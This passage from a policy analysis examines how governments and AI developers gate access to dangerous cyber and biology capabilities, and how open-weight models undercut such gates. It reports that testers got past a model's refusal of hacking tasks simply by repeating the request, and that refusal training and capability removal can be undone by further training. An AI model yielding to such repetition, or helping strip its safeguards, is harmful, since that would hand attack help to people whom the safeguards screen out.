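Governments can draw on secret intelligence about attackers and, unlike companies, they answer to voters. Even Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, provided a law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

Officials have the opposite bias from developers. They may get the blame if an approved user attacks a power grid, but they get little credit when a hospital fixes a flaw. If the possible harm is 100,000 times the benefit, an official who counted only a tenth of the benefit would lower the highest acceptable chance of harm from about 10 in a million to 1 in a million. Many legitimate users would then lose access.

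The government also had its own interests in June. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a security risk in a dispute over the use of AI in war, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic was suing. Just Security reported speculation that officials were targeting the company. The limits on OpenAI two weeks later make that less likely, though they came as a request, while Anthropic received an order. Trump had also suggested that the government might own part of the leading AI companies. If it did, it would profit from their sales and so have a conflict of interest similar to theirs.

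Another conflict could arise at the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. Under the June order, its director helps set the classified threshold and then decides which models cross it. Because the NSA has its own uses for undiscovered flaws, it may not be the best judge of which defenders should get a tool for finding them.

The Commerce Department chose the restriction on June 12, and two weeks later it also decided who could have an exemption. Warrants have a separation that this arrangement lacked, because the judge who reviews them works for the government but not for the police. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that appointees were choosing which companies got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

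### The rules since August

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies on August 4, but didn't publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said it defines neither term clearly. Developers can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review. During the review, they reportedly must keep the model in a secure environment, log access in detail and limit their own employees' use. Open-weight models appear to be exempt.

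Companies may find it hard to decline. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, cites Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who calls the framework a soft compliance system because a company can't really refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. The June order supports this view. Lutnick withdrew the order without settling whether the department had the power to issue it, so companies can't be sure there won't be another.

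As of September 10, the framework was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On October 9, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that there were no established criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

The framework covers early access to new models. Once a model is on general sale, the developer normally decides which customers get looser safeguards, although the government helps vet applicants for Anthropic's most restricted cyber tier. The hospital's application for penetration testing would therefore go to Anthropic.

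### Proposals for an independent body

The most detailed proposal before Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the bill on July 23 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and it was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Commerce Department would license private organisations to assess whether each very large developer has an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk. An outside auditor would then certify that the developer follows its plan. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes that it doesn't set detailed technical standards in law and would let Commerce intervene directly only if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

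Fathom, another supporter, argues that competition would encourage licensed verifiers to improve their methods, and that the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved inadequate. But competition could also encourage leniency if developers can choose their verifier, much as some police officers in Utah seemed to choose their judge by timing their warrant applications. The threat of losing a licence would help only if someone noticed the inadequate work.

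A second proposal copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. A contributor to Lawfare proposed a version for AI in April, and Google adopted the idea in June. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) describes an industry-backed organisation that would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he wanted such a body running by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration was also considering one, under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Industry funding would let the body hire experts without waiting for Congress, but the largest developers would provide most of the money and could gain influence over the rules.

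Both plans would put an independent body in charge of checking developers and their models, but that body would not decide whether a particular hospital gets an exploit. An auditor might confirm that Anthropic follows its vetting rules without examining whether it refused the right people.

The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what organisations do. It also wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors of the government's tests of frontier models. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and the outside assessment would add time and cost.

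A biosecurity organisation, for example, already decides who may have the sensitive data from the Microsoft-led test of DNA screening software. But it controls access to only one set of data, while an AI company may have to judge thousands of applications, some of them urgent. An independent board could leave routine decisions to the company, hear appeals and check a random sample of approvals.

Sampling would work better for ordinary security tools than for the most dangerous biology. If the board checked 300 approved uses and found no harmful ones, the true rate of harmful use could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate was below 10 in a million, the board would have to check about 300,000 uses and find no harmful ones. For capabilities this dangerous, it would need to review each project before the developer approved it.

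### Appeals and unequal access

Refusals need review as much as approvals do. Federal law lets prosecutors appeal when a judge refuses a wiretap. Anthropic lets applicants it has refused cyber access reapply after a week, but Anthropic also decides the new application. It is unclear how much Anthropic and OpenAI tell the people they refuse, or whether anyone outside either company can overturn a decision.

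An impostor can use the reasons for a decision to write a better application. A developer could still tell the hospital, for example, that it hadn't shown it owned the server, and share the full assessment only with an independent reviewer. The developer could also publish anonymised summaries of difficult cases, so that outsiders could see whether it treated similar applicants alike. In June, outsiders couldn't even learn the names of the roughly 20 customers with access to Sol.

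Small companies have complained mostly about the government's process for reviewing models. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its August previews. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups from the left and right urged Trump to publish the framework, though they accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential. They argued that secrecy could entrench the largest laboratories. Nolan reports that people disagree about whether the exemption for open-weight models helps their developers by sparing them a review or hurts them because customers may prefer models that look government-approved.

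That evidence is about firms that make AI models, not firms that want to use restricted ones. The entry requirements offer some clues about users. A new security firm may lack the registration history and certified staff that Anthropic asks for, and an independent researcher can't apply for its higher cyber tiers. The lists of approved organisations in June also favoured established institutions, since officials could recognise the operator of a power grid more easily than a talented person working alone.

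People outside the United States have the least say when an American agency decides. The June 12 order treated a Canadian hospital engineer the same way as a Chinese intelligence officer. An exemption two weeks later would have let the engineer use Mythos as an employee of an approved American hospital, but it offered no obvious route for a Toronto hospital running the same vulnerable software. Published criteria based on what an organisation does could treat the two hospitals equally, but only if the government allowed foreign organisations to qualify.

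## What does a gate achieve when the same capability is available without one?

The hospital's security team and the person with a grudge against the hospital could both get the exploit without applying to anyone. Either could download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can run, and ask it for the exploit on their own computers.

A use gate works only if somebody receives each request and can refuse it. The developer of an open-weight model can list permitted uses in a licence, but never sees what people ask. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after release, but users can often reverse it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers repeated the request a few times until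 it complied.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can still screen its own customers, but a customer it turns away can run the same model somewhere else.

### When an attacker can go elsewhere

Suppose an attacker who is refused would get equivalent help from another source with probability s. A refusal then prevents only (1 − s)H of harm on average, and the approval rule becomes:

q < B/(B + (1 − s)H)

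At H = 10,000,000B, the provider in the earlier example had to refuse everyone, because 5.6 in a million of the requests that passed its gate were harmful and the limit was 0.1 in a million. If s is 0.99, refusing a harmful request prevents only 100,000B of harm. The limit then rises to about 10 in a million, so the provider should approve requests that pass the gate. The decision switches from refusal to approval once s is above about 0.98.

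This calculation assumes that honest applicants can't get equivalent help elsewhere. If they could also find it with probability 0.99, the benefit of approving them would shrink by the same factor as the harm, and the provider should refuse as before. Alternatives therefore favour approval only when attackers can switch to them more easily than defenders can. That may often be true, since a hospital might need weeks to clear a new model for use on its network, while a ransomware gang would skip that step.

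The argument can also mislead when every provider uses it. Imagine five companies with equally capable models and no open-weight equivalent. Each reasons that the other four would help the attacker anyway, sets s at 0.99 and approves the request. Each is right about the others, but only because they all reason the same way. Together they cause about 56B of expected harm for every approved request, for a benefit of about 1B. They could have prevented nearly all of that harm by refusing together. A provider should therefore ask what help would remain if every company relying on this argument refused. The main remaining source would be open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them.

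The value of s also depends on what the attacker wants to do. Government testers gave Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, 41 tasks involving flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 never ran code of its choice, whereas the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. For an attacker relying on K3, s would have been close to 0 for a Chrome exploit and much higher for simpler work. A provider that used one value of s for all hacking would make the wrong gating decision for at least one of these uses.

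### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. Its tests of open-weight models from 2025 had found them 6 to 10 months behind closed models.

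CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

In October, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from several hacking tests. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 160. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report scores of 165 for Claude Mythos Preview and 171 for the two leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

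The gap in general ability between closed and open-weight models is smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model.

| What the test measures | Date | Best open-weight model tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
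| Index of hacking tests | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| General ability | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, American models only | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

None of these figures covers biology, and AISI warns against generalising from its cyber results to other capabilities. The general gap of about three months is a rough guide for chatbots that answer biology questions. For specialised biological tools there may be no gap, because their developers often publish the best version.

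Gates may be one reason open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. A White House adviser accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that, if K3 did learn mostly from Claude, its training data would have included few answers about advanced attacks, because Anthropic's classifiers block them. A gate would then delay imitators as well as block attackers, which would keep s lower for longer. But this is only a hypothesis, and any delay may be short, since Moonshot's next model was far better at hacking three months later.

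In June, Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that they could release such models without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had matched it by October, when GPT-6 Astra scored six points above Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. The best open-weight model was still five points below Mythos Preview. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, one should match Mythos Preview by about November, slightly before the earliest date Anthropic forecast. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, had also expected open models to catch up within months.

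### Removing a capability before release

The developer of an open-weight model can't judge requests, but it can decide what the model learns. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on November 4. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

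| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. A likely reason is that exploiting a flaw takes mostly ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot couldn't remove without ruining the product.

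Moonshot said it aimed not to extend what freely available models can do. By its own account it succeeded, since the released version scored below DeepSeek's model and the uncut version would have scored above it. However, this standard has the same weakness as the five companies' argument. If each developer stays just below the best open model, one careless release raises the limit for all of them.

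Removal is also the purest form of capability gating, because the hospital can't apply to get the ability back. It may not last, since anyone with the weights can train the model further. In the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, restoring a removed subject took seven times as much text as undoing a standard method of suppression. Removal is therefore harder to undo than the alternatives, but a determined group could still reverse it.

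### Biological models that anyone can download

Few biological models have even this much protection. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. Many of the tools hardly need any, though, such as those that predict whether two proteins will interact. A 2025 assessment by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is more informative because it rated tools by their potential for misuse. It placed 13 of 57 leading tools in its most worrying category, and eight of those 13 were fully open.

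The usual safeguard is to leave hazardous data out of training, as the developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 did. Further training can undo this, but it takes data and some expertise, so the safeguard still protects against novices. It protects much less against trained biologists, who are also the people most able to use the results.

### Has the extra time helped?

If open-weight models eventually match every restricted one, a gate can only delay misuse. AISI calls the gap between open and closed models preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers have something similar. The delay is worthwhile if defenders use it to make those fixes.

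Large organisations that maintain their own software have made good use of restricted access to Mythos Preview. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. But businesses also patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, which then ran on a weaker model that anyone could buy, so some of the progress didn't depend on restricted access.

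Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have been much slower. On May 22, according to figures that Openwall (2026) posted to its security mailing list, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 that had patches. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patches. The share with a patch doubled from about 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. At that average pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. It could take less time, because Anthropic doesn't hear of every fix and some of the reported flaws will turn out not to need a patch.

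VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a bleaker account, reporting that Anthropic had marked only 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed and had added just 15 fixes since early September. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two sets of figures and found that the 217 are the findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. The 629 figure is the better measure of safety. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed quietly in their own products, so both understate what the head start achieved.

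The quality of the reports matters too, because every mistaken one takes time that a volunteer could have spent on a real flaw. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and rated six as low severity, with the other nine still pending. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down.

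This backlog is the best argument against relying on delay. Six more months of restricted access would help Mozilla but do little for a project with two volunteers and 50 unread reports. Funding people to check and repair code would probably make such projects safer than a longer gate would. Even after a patch is finished, users remain exposed until they receive it, and *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that an open-weight model can exploit that interval.

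Others doubt that the delay prevented much harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released the weights of Mythos in April. He thought that GLM-5.3 had already reached the same level, and he saw little sign of disaster a month after its release. A wave of critical flaws and reported hacks followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. The October wave doesn't settle the question, because a rise in disclosed flaws can mean that defenders are finding more of them. According to VulnCheck, attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which could mean either that the flaws were minor or that the fixes came in time.

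Open-weight models also help defenders whom a gate keeps out. Hugging Face turned to one, GLM-5.2, during July's break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face employs AI engineers who could set up a new model during an incident, so its experience is weak evidence of what an ordinary hospital could manage.

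### Controls at the physical step

Some people would put most of the effort to prevent biological attacks into controlling the physical steps. A model can give someone a design for a virus, but that person still needs DNA, equipment and somewhere to work. A DNA company that screens its orders can stop a design from an open-weight model as easily as one from Claude, whether or not anyone has removed the model's safeguards. Screening also leaves a vaccine researcher free to ask a model anything. In the approval rule, reliable screening would lower H, since a harmful answer would less often lead to a harmful virus.

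Screening isn't yet reliable, as the MIT test showed, and the new American rules, which bind only federally funded buyers, don't take full effect until October 2027. If open-weight models are three to seven months behind, they will probably match today's restricted models before then. A gate on biology models could cover only part of that period, which is a reason to bring the screening rules forward as well as keep the gate.

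Software attacks have no comparable physical step. Someone can find a flaw, write the exploit and break in without ordering anything from a supplier. The nearest equivalent is the target's computer, where a patch stops an exploit whichever model wrote it.
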